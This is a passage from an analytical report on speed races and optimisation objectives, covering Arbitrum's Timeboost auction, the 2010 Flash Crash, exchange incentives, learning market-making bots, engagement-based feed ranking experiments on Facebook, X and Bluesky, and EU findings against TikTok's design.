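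Messias and Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, followed the auction for a year and are much more critical. They found that 30% of the transactions sent with the head start failed, and concluded that Timeboost had moved wasteful transactions from the ordinary queue to the fast one. This is compatible with the fall in repeated transactions. The failure rate for all transactions on Arbitrum fell slightly, from 13.8% before the launch to 12.6% after it, and a transaction can fail for reasons other than a race, since a trader in the fast lane cannot see which ordinary transactions are already waiting.

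Their data do show that the race continued in the ordinary queue. After the launch, about 64% of the trades that exploited price gaps with conventional exchanges still went through without a head start. The winner of a one-minute round used its head start in only about 11% of the round's blocks (the groups in which Arbitrum records transactions), so other traders still had plenty of opportunities.

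The auction also depended on very few bidders. Two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini Capital, and a reseller, Kairos, won 99.74% of the rounds between them. Bidding for a whole minute in advance is difficult, as *TimeBoost* (2025) also found. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi, 2026) compared the top bids with the profits that followed. The rank correlation was 0.45 for single minutes that Wintermute won and 0.34 for those that Selini won, but 0.80 over an hour. The firms were much better at predicting which hours would be profitable than which minutes would be.

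Kairos offered a way around this. It buys the head start for a minute at a time and resells it one transaction at a time, partly through small auctions held every 100 milliseconds or so. On 12 February 2026 Wintermute and Selini began to use Kairos and largely stopped bidding against each other. Six days later, Arbitrum responded by raising its minimum price from 0.001 to 0.0075 ether, Ethereum's currency. Almost everyone stopped bidding, and only 194 rounds received a bid in the following week. Arbitrum then restored the old minimum. Kairos won about 78% of the rounds from then until the data end on 12 March.

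The winner typically paid 62.7% of its own bid before the change and 14.8% afterwards. Messias and Torres, whose data run into April, found that the average price fell from between $10 and $30 a round to $5.65. The trading firms' estimated profits, before the cost of access, stayed about the same. Mamageishvili and colleagues could not see what the firms paid Kairos and found no proof of an explicit agreement. Still, much of the money that had gone to Arbitrum must now be going to the firms, to Kairos or to both.

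Timeboost therefore reduced the race without ending it, and turned part of it into payments to Arbitrum while two strong bidders competed. When that competition weakened, Arbitrum lost most of the payments but kept granting the head start. The race also reappeared inside the fast lane. In one block that Messias and Torres examined, Kairos sent six customers' transactions together and four failed, although each of the six succeeded when the researchers replayed it alone.

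### Trading halts and the crash of 6 May 2010

A trading halt stops everyone in a market from trading for a set time, usually after a sharp change in price. A kill switch stops one trader by cancelling its orders and blocking new ones. Both act on a system that is already running and do not change its objective.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 began when a fund manager used an algorithm with a badly chosen objective to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the joint report by the SEC and the American futures regulator, the algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, it would sell 900 in the next, and if they exchanged 50,000, it would sell 4,500. Its selling set off more trading among high-frequency firms, and because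 its objective tied its sales to volume, the algorithm escalated by selling faster.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The algorithm starts to sell contracts worth about $4.1 billion in total |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 pm | The futures price falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 pm | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
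| 2:45:28 pm | The Chicago exchange's software halts futures trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to recover |
| About 2:51 pm | The algorithm finishes selling |
| 3:00 pm | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

According to research that Aldridge cites, high-frequency firms did not cause the crash but amplified it as other traders withdrew. The halt worked because it gave buyers five seconds to return. The halt did not change the algorithm, which carried on selling under the same instruction for more than five minutes, but this did little harm once there were enough buyers.

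The halt covered only the futures, and investors made more than 20,000 share trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. American exchanges have since introduced automatic pauses for individual shares, but these have drawbacks too. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 of them, and traders struggled to price funds holding shares that had stopped trading.

A kill switch would have stopped the fund manager's algorithm itself, but someone would first have had to see a reason to use it, and the algorithm was doing what its user had asked. By the time the damage was obvious, an automatic halt was only a few minutes away. Halts and kill switches are therefore useful when a system fails suddenly and visibly, but they won't slow the everyday competition for speed, in which no single trade looks like an emergency.

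### Why exchanges keep selling speed

Budish, Lee and Shim built a model to explain why American exchanges haven't used batch auctions to win customers from their rivals, even if the auctions would save investors money. Budish (2023) summarises the model in *Viewpoint*. American investors can trade any listed share on any exchange, and brokers' software compares prices across all of them. This forces exchanges to charge almost nothing for trading, around a hundredth of a cent per share on each side. Selling speed is much more profitable. Exchanges rent space for traders' computers beside their own and sell faster connections and data, which together earn American stock exchanges more than $1 billion a year.

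In the model, the first exchange to adopt batch auctions succeeds. It offers better prices, which investors find easily, and it can charge for trading. But rivals can easily copy the design. Once several exchanges offer batch auctions, competition pushes their trading fees back to zero, and nobody pays for speed any more.

Suppose five exchanges each earn $200 million a year from speed. One of them switches and earns $600 million in the first year, then nothing once the others have copied it. After three years it has earned the same total as if it had not switched, and after that it falls behind. All five might reasonably prefer not to switch. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two notification apps, except that the players repeat the game and their cooperation preserves the race instead of ending it.

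Budish and his co-authors show that this outcome is possible but not inevitable, since their model also allows an exchange to switch first. They therefore think that a regulator may not need to impose batch auctions, and that a smaller intervention to make the first switch worthwhile could be enough. European periodic auctions offer some support for this view. Aldridge notes that they grew after the European Union capped dark trading, which gave traders a reason to look for an alternative. But many of these auctions still depended on the continuous market for their prices. A 2019 review by ESMA found that traders had tied 99.9% of the orders to prices set elsewhere.

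The race for speed may also persist for political reasons. Latency arbitrage costs each investor so little per trade that few have reason to campaign against it. The handful of firms that win most races have a strong reason to defend the current rules, because they have billions of dollars a year at stake.

Capponi and Zhu suggest that auctions for a head start could avoid the exchanges' objection, because the exchange keeps the proceeds. Arbitrum's experience makes this less convincing. An exchange that gave up its steady income from data and connections would depend on a few large trading firms to keep bidding against one another.

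### The trade-through rule and 23-hour trading

In the United States, the trade-through rule (Rule 611) currently prevents an exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. A new exchange with a narrower spread therefore receives some orders even if brokers would rather send them elsewhere.

On 11 June 2026 the SEC voted unanimously to propose scrapping the rule, saying it raised costs and complexity and was no longer necessary (Gillison, 2026, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the rule "a grave misstep", according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*. It remains in force, but changes could come in early 2027, according to Lyudvig (2026) in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*.

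Scrapping the rule could help or hinder a redesign. An exchange that adopted batch auctions would no longer be guaranteed orders and would have to persuade brokers to use it, which weakens Budish's argument that the first adopter will succeed. But the rule protects only prices that traders can access immediately. The SEC decided in 2016 that a delay of less than a millisecond was short enough, which let IEX qualify. An auction every tenth of a second would be too slow to qualify, so scrapping the rule would remove a disadvantage for slower exchanges. The rule has also encouraged trading to spread across many exchanges, each of which gives fast traders another price to compare and another connection to buy. If some exchanges closed, there could be fewer races.

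Exchanges are also competing to stay open longer. On Sunday 6 December 2026, NYSE Arca, Nasdaq, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X began overnight trading, as EconoTimes reports in *Five U.S. Exchanges Launch 23-Hour Trading, Five Days a Week* (2026). The new session runs from 9 pm to 4 am, and trading then continues until 8 pm, leaving an hour for maintenance.

The exchanges present longer trading hours mainly as a service to overseas investors. Morningstar's *NYSE Just Extended Options Trading Hours. It's Only the Beginning* (2026) describes them as part of a fight for survival against cryptocurrency platforms that never close. This report counts the change as growth rather than speed, because exchanges are adding hours without making any trade faster. The change fits Budish's model, in which exchanges compete hard for trading but have little reason to end the speed race they profit from.

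Demand for these hours is still small. Overnight trading made up 0.8% of American share trading between April and June 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021, according to figures quoted in ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Analysts expect wider spreads and larger price swings at night, when fewer people are trading. Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026) reports that regulators have added temporary protections against volatility and revised the rules on trading halts for the new session. Halts may matter more when markets have only an hour between trading days to recover from a mistake.

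### Market-making bots that stopped competing

Competition doesn't always make profit-seeking algorithms act more aggressively. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026) summarises simulations by three finance professors, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, in which market makers learned their prices by trial and error. Investors buy from whichever bot quotes the lowest price, so in theory the bots should undercut one another until none makes a profit. In the simulations, prices fell at first and then stalled, with some bots quoting almost twice the competitive level even after about a million simulated trades.

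The researchers attribute the bots' higher prices to noise. Undercutting a rival raises a bot's average profit, but the result of any single trade depends heavily on luck, such as whether the buyer knows something the bot does not. Suppose that undercutting earns an extra 0.2 cents on average, while the profit on a typical trade varies by 10 cents either way. A bot would need about 20,000 trades at each price to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. If it tries the lower price a few hundred times and happens to lose money, it may go back to the higher price and stop experimenting.

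Smaller price steps can make this worse. Regulators set a minimum step between prices, called the tick size, and usually expect a smaller tick to make undercutting easier. But a smaller tick also gives the bots more prices to test, so they learn less about each one. In the example above, halving the tick might halve the gain from undercutting by one step. The bot would then need four times as many trades at each price to detect the gain, and would have twice as many prices to try. In some of the simulations, a smaller tick widened the spread. American regulators have already cut the tick from a cent to half a cent for some shares.

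These bots are simpler than the systems that real trading firms use, and the researchers think that billions of trades might teach them to compete properly. Adding rivals also made the bots more competitive, because the gains from undercutting became easier to detect. But they still settled on prices early, despite having an unbounded objective and direct competitors, which might be expected to produce a race. They stopped because they learned poorly, and the investors who traded with them paid higher prices as a result.

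## Ranking feeds by something other than engagement: Facebook and X

The stock market redesigns mostly change how or when traders' orders take effect, rather than traders' objectives. That approach would do little for a social media feed, which accelerates by increasing engagement rather than by reacting faster. A more natural redesign is to change what the feed's ranking system rewards. Facebook tried this across its platform in 2018, and researchers have since tested other rankings on volunteers who use X (formerly Twitter), Facebook, Reddit and Bluesky.

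### How a feed scores a post

To rank a post, the system estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions, such as liking the post or replying to it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including watching a video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*).

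Suppose the system is choosing between a friend's holiday photo and a political insult. The user is more likely to like the photo but more likely to reply to the insult.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 1 like | Score if a reply counts as 27 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Political insult | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.13 |

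The photo ranks first when a like and a reply count equally, but the insult ranks first once a reply is worth more than 5 likes. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both cases. Better predictions would not move the photo up, because the system already predicts correctly what the user will do.

Weights can also be negative. Twitter's 2023 formula sharply lowered the scores of posts that the user was likely to report or ask to see less of. This resembles the annoyance term in the notification example and has the same weakness, since many annoyed users never complain.

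### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family, over videos and articles that people watch or read passively. He argued that this would be better for users' well-being and expected it to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. The company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), which drew on internal documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen, reported that users had been commenting and interacting less during 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using the platform.

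The same documents listed the weights. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, was worth 5, as was sharing a post without adding text. A substantial comment was worth 30. Further multipliers depended on how closely the two people were connected. If the replies in the example above are substantial comments, the holiday photo scores 0.50 under these weights and the political insult scores 1.25.

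Facebook wanted to encourage conversations, but its formula could only count comments, and people comment on posts that anger them. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that posts about political opponents attracted especially many comments and reactions. The angry face was the most common reaction across their studies. They concluded that the change in ranking may have helped promote hostility between political groups, although they could not observe the ranking system.

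According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's own researchers also found that misinformation and toxic or violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had changed what they published to suit the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. These are the parties' own accounts, and the parties may have had other reasons to become more negative. Facebook disputed the reporting and argued that its ranking was not the cause of political division.

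Facebook later changed the formula in stages. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported that the company cut the value of an angry reaction from 5 likes to 4 in 2018, to 1.5 in 2020 and to zero that September. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall. In 2020 Facebook also stopped boosting political and health posts because they were predicted to set off long chains of resharing. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend this change to other subjects if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, according to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz.

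The 2018 change therefore replaced one engagement measure with another. It changed what people saw, which is evidence that a feed's objective matters. But the new measure also had no upper limit, and within two years the company was protecting it from changes that its staff thought would help users.

### Users who scroll for longer than they want to

A company that cared only about its users' happiness could make a similar mistake. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform with this aim, which has to learn what users want by watching what they do. But people act on impulse as well as on reflection. For example, a guest who empties a bowl of crisps may be hoping that the host won't refill it.

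In the model, a user looks at posts one at a time. After each post there is a probability *q* that the user would, on reflection, still like to see more. The user therefore wants 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average before having had enough. Each of these posts is worth *v*, and the time it takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere. But each post also has a probability *p* of triggering an impulse that carries the user straight on to the next one, whether or not they have had enough. Once they have, they see another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average before an impulse fails to arrive and they can leave. These posts are worth nothing to them and still take up time. This gives:

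session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so the user wants 10 posts. The platform then makes its posts harder and harder to resist.

| Chance of an impulse (*p*) | Posts wanted | Posts not wanted | Session length | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
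| 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 10 | 24 | 34 | −4 |

To a platform that measures session length, every step except the last looks like an improvement. At the last step, a visit does the user more harm than good. The user can foresee this, so they stop opening the app and their engagement falls from 29 posts to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and suggest that it could explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts.

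Longer sessions can also mean that the posts have improved. Suppose the platform leaves the chance of an impulse at 0.5 but improves its posts so that the user wants 18 of them instead of 10. The session lasts 19 posts, as it did when *p* was 0.9, but the user's net benefit is 35 instead of 11. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell whether it has improved its posts or made impulses more likely. More data of the same kind or a stronger optimiser won't help. The platform needs another kind of evidence, such as survey answers, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount could be useful.

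The model assumes that a person's considered wishes are the ones that count. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than stated preferences, partly because people may give survey answers that make them look good. Someone who asks for more documentaries and watches none might be weak-willed, or might only like the idea of documentaries. But the model only requires that some users regret some of their scrolling, which is hard to doubt.

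### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues measured the gap between behaviour and stated preferences on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants read the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

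Twitter's ranking selected tweets that were angrier than the most recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to political opponents by 0.24. (By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) Participants wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they wanted the ranked ones less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so these results count against the view that engagement reveals what people want.

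The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the 20 or so they had collected. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's. Most of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own party, but about as many on the opposing one.

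Many tweets had equal scores, and the researchers had broken these ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility to political opponents, the feed contained much less of this hostility and did not tilt further towards the reader's own side. The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a real platform might be able to find friendlier tweets from political opponents.

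Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap by comparing people's values with their feeds. They asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify those values in posts. The posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the values that X's ranking promoted correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15).

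Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. A ranking that counts a reply as up to 27 likes could treat disagreement as a sign that people like a post, and show them more posts they disagree with. There is little direct evidence for this, because the researchers could analyse only 961 actions by 149 people, and replies were 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies.

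### Experiments on live feeds

Audits and surveys can show how feeds differ, but not how people respond to a different feed over weeks or months. The simplest alternative is a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the platform's algorithmic feed or its chronological one in summer 2023, and paid them to keep it for seven weeks.

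Participants who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on several issues, by around 0.1 standard deviations. Those who switched the other way did not move back. The algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative political activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching to the chronological feed. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization, or hostility towards supporters of the opposing party.

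A chronological feed had clearer benefits on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that a feed ranked by predicted engagement showed users roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The third feed gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to toxic posts. Its users saw less outrage than those with the engagement feed and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to a platform with more political disagreement.

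Other researchers have rearranged the platform's own feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a language model. The model flagged any political post that showed at least four of eight signs of hostility to democracy or to political opponents, such as support for partisan violence. The extension then moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

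The experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with no changes to the feed in the first three. When the extension moved hostile posts down, participants saw about 91% fewer of them than the comparison group did. They ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding hostile posts made participants 2.48 degrees colder. Those who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference was gone by the final survey.

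A much longer experiment tested whether such effects would last. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to propose better rankings, chose three entries and added two of their own. They used a browser extension to run all five on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Each of the 9,386 participants had either one of the new rankings on all three platforms or the usual feeds.

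- Uprank Bridging moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same, and moved down posts with qualities such as insult and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced some political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
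- Add News inserted articles from 95 reliable and politically varied sources.

Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and the other party fell by about 1.5 degrees, which would reverse roughly two and a half years of its long-term rise in the United States. The two most effective rankings were "Add News" (0.044 standard deviations) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042).

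The new feeds were slightly less pleasant to use. An index of good and bad experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall, and by 0.068 for Add News. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" feed had no statistically significant effect on the index, so it seems to be the best of the five. Its formula is also simple, a weighted sum like the platforms' own, but it adds up qualities of the post instead of predictions about what the user will do.

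These experiments left the engagement objective in place. The two bridging rankings could only reorder the first few dozen posts each platform had already chosen, so they could not move up a thoughtful post that the platform had ranked 5,000th. The other three rankings could add other posts, but only from lists of sources the researchers had prepared. A platform that ranked all its posts this way might see larger effects, particularly if politicians and journalists began to write for the new ranking, as the Polish party did for Facebook's.

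### What happened to time spent

Platforms that sell advertising have a reason to reject a redesign that makes people spend less time on them. The experimental results differ on how large this obstacle is.

| Change to the feed | Effect on time or use |
|---|---|
| X: chronological to algorithmic (Gauthier and colleagues) | Self-reported engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
| X: algorithmic to chronological (Gauthier and colleagues) | Self-reported engagement down 0.06 standard deviations, not statistically significant |
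| X: fewer hostile political posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | No significant change in time in the 2024 version of the study, somewhat less time in the published version |
| Facebook, Reddit and X: five new rankings combined (Stray and colleagues) | Down 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, up 0.32 on X |
| Bluesky: engagement, chronological and diversified feeds (Northwestern University) | No significant effect of the engagement feed on posting, liking or sharing |
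| Twitter: simulated ranking by stated preference (Milli and colleagues) | None to measure, because nobody used the feed |

Chronological feeds seem to reduce engagement more than the other options. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* cites earlier experiments in which either switching to a chronological feed or leaving Facebook reduced usage and engagement by 20% to 50%. The effect appears much smaller in Gauthier and colleagues' results for X, but these come from survey answers, and people are poor judges of how long they spend scrolling.

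Even small changes to a ranking can affect usage, so a company has reason to be nervous about reordering its whole feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign on a video platform that changed at most one in 400 of the recommendations a user received. Total usage rose by about 2% that week, and usage at night rose by nearly 15%.

The two accounts of Piccardi and colleagues' experiment differ on whether seeing fewer hostile posts reduced the time people spent on X. The 2024 version found no significant difference and concluded that any effect was likely to be small. According to ScienceBlog, the published version found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The Decoder also reports less time and fewer likes. An experiment with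 about 700 people in the relevant group can easily fail to detect a difference that would matter to an advertising company.

Stray and colleagues' larger experiment gives the best estimates. Time spent on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day. For someone who spends half an hour a day there, this is about 1.2%, or roughly a quarter of the 5% increase that Meta announced to investors in 2025. That is a small loss for a society that wants less political hostility, but a company would have to bear it alone and might lose the time to a rival. The experiment also measured use only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

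On X, more surprisingly, four of the five rankings appeared to increase the time people spent there, and only Diverse Approval reduced it. If X's ranking were already the best possible one for keeping people on the platform, an outsider's change should have reduced that time. Stray and colleagues infer that platforms have not always found the best available trade-off between their own interests and society's. At least some redesigns may therefore do the platform no harm, as with Facebook's angry reactions. But a company that adopted a ranking because it increased viewing time would still be pursuing growth, and might abandon it if one that promoted more hostile posts increased viewing time further.

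### Surveys and retention as objectives

Platforms already use some measures other than engagement. YouTube has long used survey answers to bring its recommendations closer to what satisfies viewers, as *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) notes. A platform might ask a small share of users whether a post was worth their time, then train a model on their answers to predict how other users would answer. It can then add this prediction to the ranking formula.

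The effect of the new term depends on its weight. In the example of the photo and the insult, suppose the user has an 80% chance of saying they want to see posts like the photo and a 20% chance of saying so about the insult. If a reply counts as 27 likes and the survey weight is 1, the photo scores 1.27 and the insult 1.33, so the insult still comes first. If the survey weight is 2, the photo comes first, with 2.07 to the insult's 1.53. A company can therefore truthfully say it considers what users say they want, even if it chooses a weight too small to change the order.

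Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms compared their experience. The experts agreed that many platforms use predicted survey answers in their rankings, and that doing so can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. The effect on retention is encouraging because it gives companies a commercial reason to use surveys, although this is the industry's own account. Engagement still dominates in practice. Users click and view posts constantly but rarely answer surveys, so predictions of their survey answers are less reliable.

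A platform can also optimise for retention itself, as Pinterest partly does. This should discourage it from exhausting its users to lengthen today's session. But in the example above from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user keeps coming back even as the posts become harder to resist and the net benefit of using the platform falls from 20 to 1. A platform that tracked only this user's retention would not detect the decline until they quit. Among millions of users, some would quit earlier, so retention would give some warning. It would still miss people who get little from the platform and stay because their friends are there.

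A platform could try to optimise well-being directly, but well-being changes much more slowly than ranking systems do. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) calls this the problem of "pace layers". A ranking system can respond to a click almost at once, while users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, according to industry research that Stray and colleagues cite. A company that makes a change every two weeks will have made about six more by then, and will struggle to tell which change made its users happier or unhappier. The same difficulty arose in Meta's year-long test of sending fewer notifications, where a short trial would have recorded only the initial drop in use.

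The effects are also likely to be small. A simple experiment needs about 17,000 questionnaire respondents in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. A large platform could manage this a few times a year, but not for every adjustment to its ranking. Stray and colleagues asked participants how often they had felt cheerful, calm and rested, and found no significant effect on well-being after several months of altered feeds. The rankings may have had no effect on well-being, or one too small to detect, but an optimiser would have had no signal to follow in either case.

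A more practical approach might be to let the system optimise a faster proxy, such as predicted survey answers, and to check that proxy against slow measures of well-being once or twice a year. If the two diverge, people can change the weights, but only if someone at the company has the authority to accept a loss of viewing time. This is one reason some regulators are turning to legal demands.

### Would the same problems arise without engagement ranking?

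All these redesigns assume that ranking causes much of the harm. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, challenge this with a simulated platform whose users are language models. Each model plays a person with a political identity and other traits taken from survey data, and can post, repost and follow other users. The platform does not predict what each user will engage with, but three familiar problems still appeared: users mostly followed people with the same politics, a few accounts received most of the attention, and more partisan accounts gained more followers and reposts.

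The researchers then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed, a ranking that favoured constructive posts, and hidden follower and repost counts. The improvements were modest, and some remedies eased one problem but worsened another. The chronological feed, for example, spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme accounts. Larooij and Törnberg think the cause is how networks grow. People repost what provokes them, reposts bring the author new followers, and those followers see and repost more of the same.

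Gauthier and colleagues found something similar among real users. People followed political activists whom X's algorithm had shown them, and kept following them after switching to a chronological feed. This would help explain why turning off an algorithm often has little effect on people's opinions. It also makes a chronological feed an imperfect baseline, because an earlier ranking may have influenced whom the user follows.

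The simulation is weaker evidence that ranking makes no difference. Language models playing partisans may be more predictable, and more partisan, than the people they imitate. The simulation can show that engagement ranking isn't necessary for these problems, but not how much it adds to them on a real platform. On Bluesky, engagement ranking increased outrage and political content by between 37% and 80% relative to a chronological feed. Epstein and colleagues' findings also suggest that ranking matters, because only the posts X promoted clashed with users' values. If the network were the whole problem, posts from the accounts users follow should have clashed with their values too.

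There is also some evidence against Larooij and Törnberg's pessimism about chronological feeds. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models how different interventions would affect a whole debate on X. In the model, a chronological feed consistently made the debate less segregated, an effect that the experiment on individual users was not designed to detect. Reminding people to think about accuracy, which doesn't change the ranking, reduced retweets slightly and had a negligible effect on segregation. This is a model too, but it takes the size of each intervention's effect from experiments on real people.

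Engagement ranking therefore seems to amplify problems that people and their networks would produce to some extent anyway. A platform that changes its ranking can probably remove some of that amplification, but its users will still follow the accounts that the old ranking helped them find. The platform could ask users to review whom they follow, or reduce how much reposts help accounts gain followers. In an earlier Facebook experiment, showing people fewer reshared posts had no detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes, according to Stray and colleagues. But the experiment changed only individual users' feeds, so it could not test how a whole network would grow if reposts mattered less.

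## The European Union's demands on TikTok's design

Since a company has little reason to give up viewing time on its own, the European Union is trying to force TikTok, the short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to change its design under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their design creates and take effective steps to reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties and issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. TikTok can contest each set before the Commission decides.

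### The findings of February, July and November

On 6 February the Commission objected to TikTok features that it considers addictive, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It argues that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode", and that TikTok overlooked signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

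The findings of 24 July concern minors' privacy more than acceleration. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), TikTok should by default show minors' videos only to people they have accepted, and should stop recommending those videos to other users. In *TikTok faces EU preliminary findings over minors' account settings*, Tar (2026) reports TikTok's reply that its teen accounts already have more than 50 privacy and safety features.

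On 6 November the Commission accused TikTok of drawing users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image through the ranking system behind its main feed, "For You". Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called this EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, including the "what I eat in a day" trend. They argue that such videos can look harmless individually but do damage through repetition, so removing the worst videos would not solve the problem.

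### How watching leads to more of the same

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. A small difference in viewing habits can have a large effect. Suppose that 5% of a user's feed is about body image, and that the user watches those videos for 20 seconds each and all others for 10. Suppose also that each subject's share of the feed equals its share of the previous day's viewing time. Out of 100 videos, the 5 on body image take up 100 of the 1,050 seconds watched, so the next day they make up 9.5% of the feed.

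| Day | Share of feed about body image | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | – |
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 17.4% | 7.9 |
| 3 | 29.6% | 12.2 |
| 4 | 45.7% | 16.1 |
| 5 | 62.7% | 17.0 |
| 6 | 77.1% | 14.4 |

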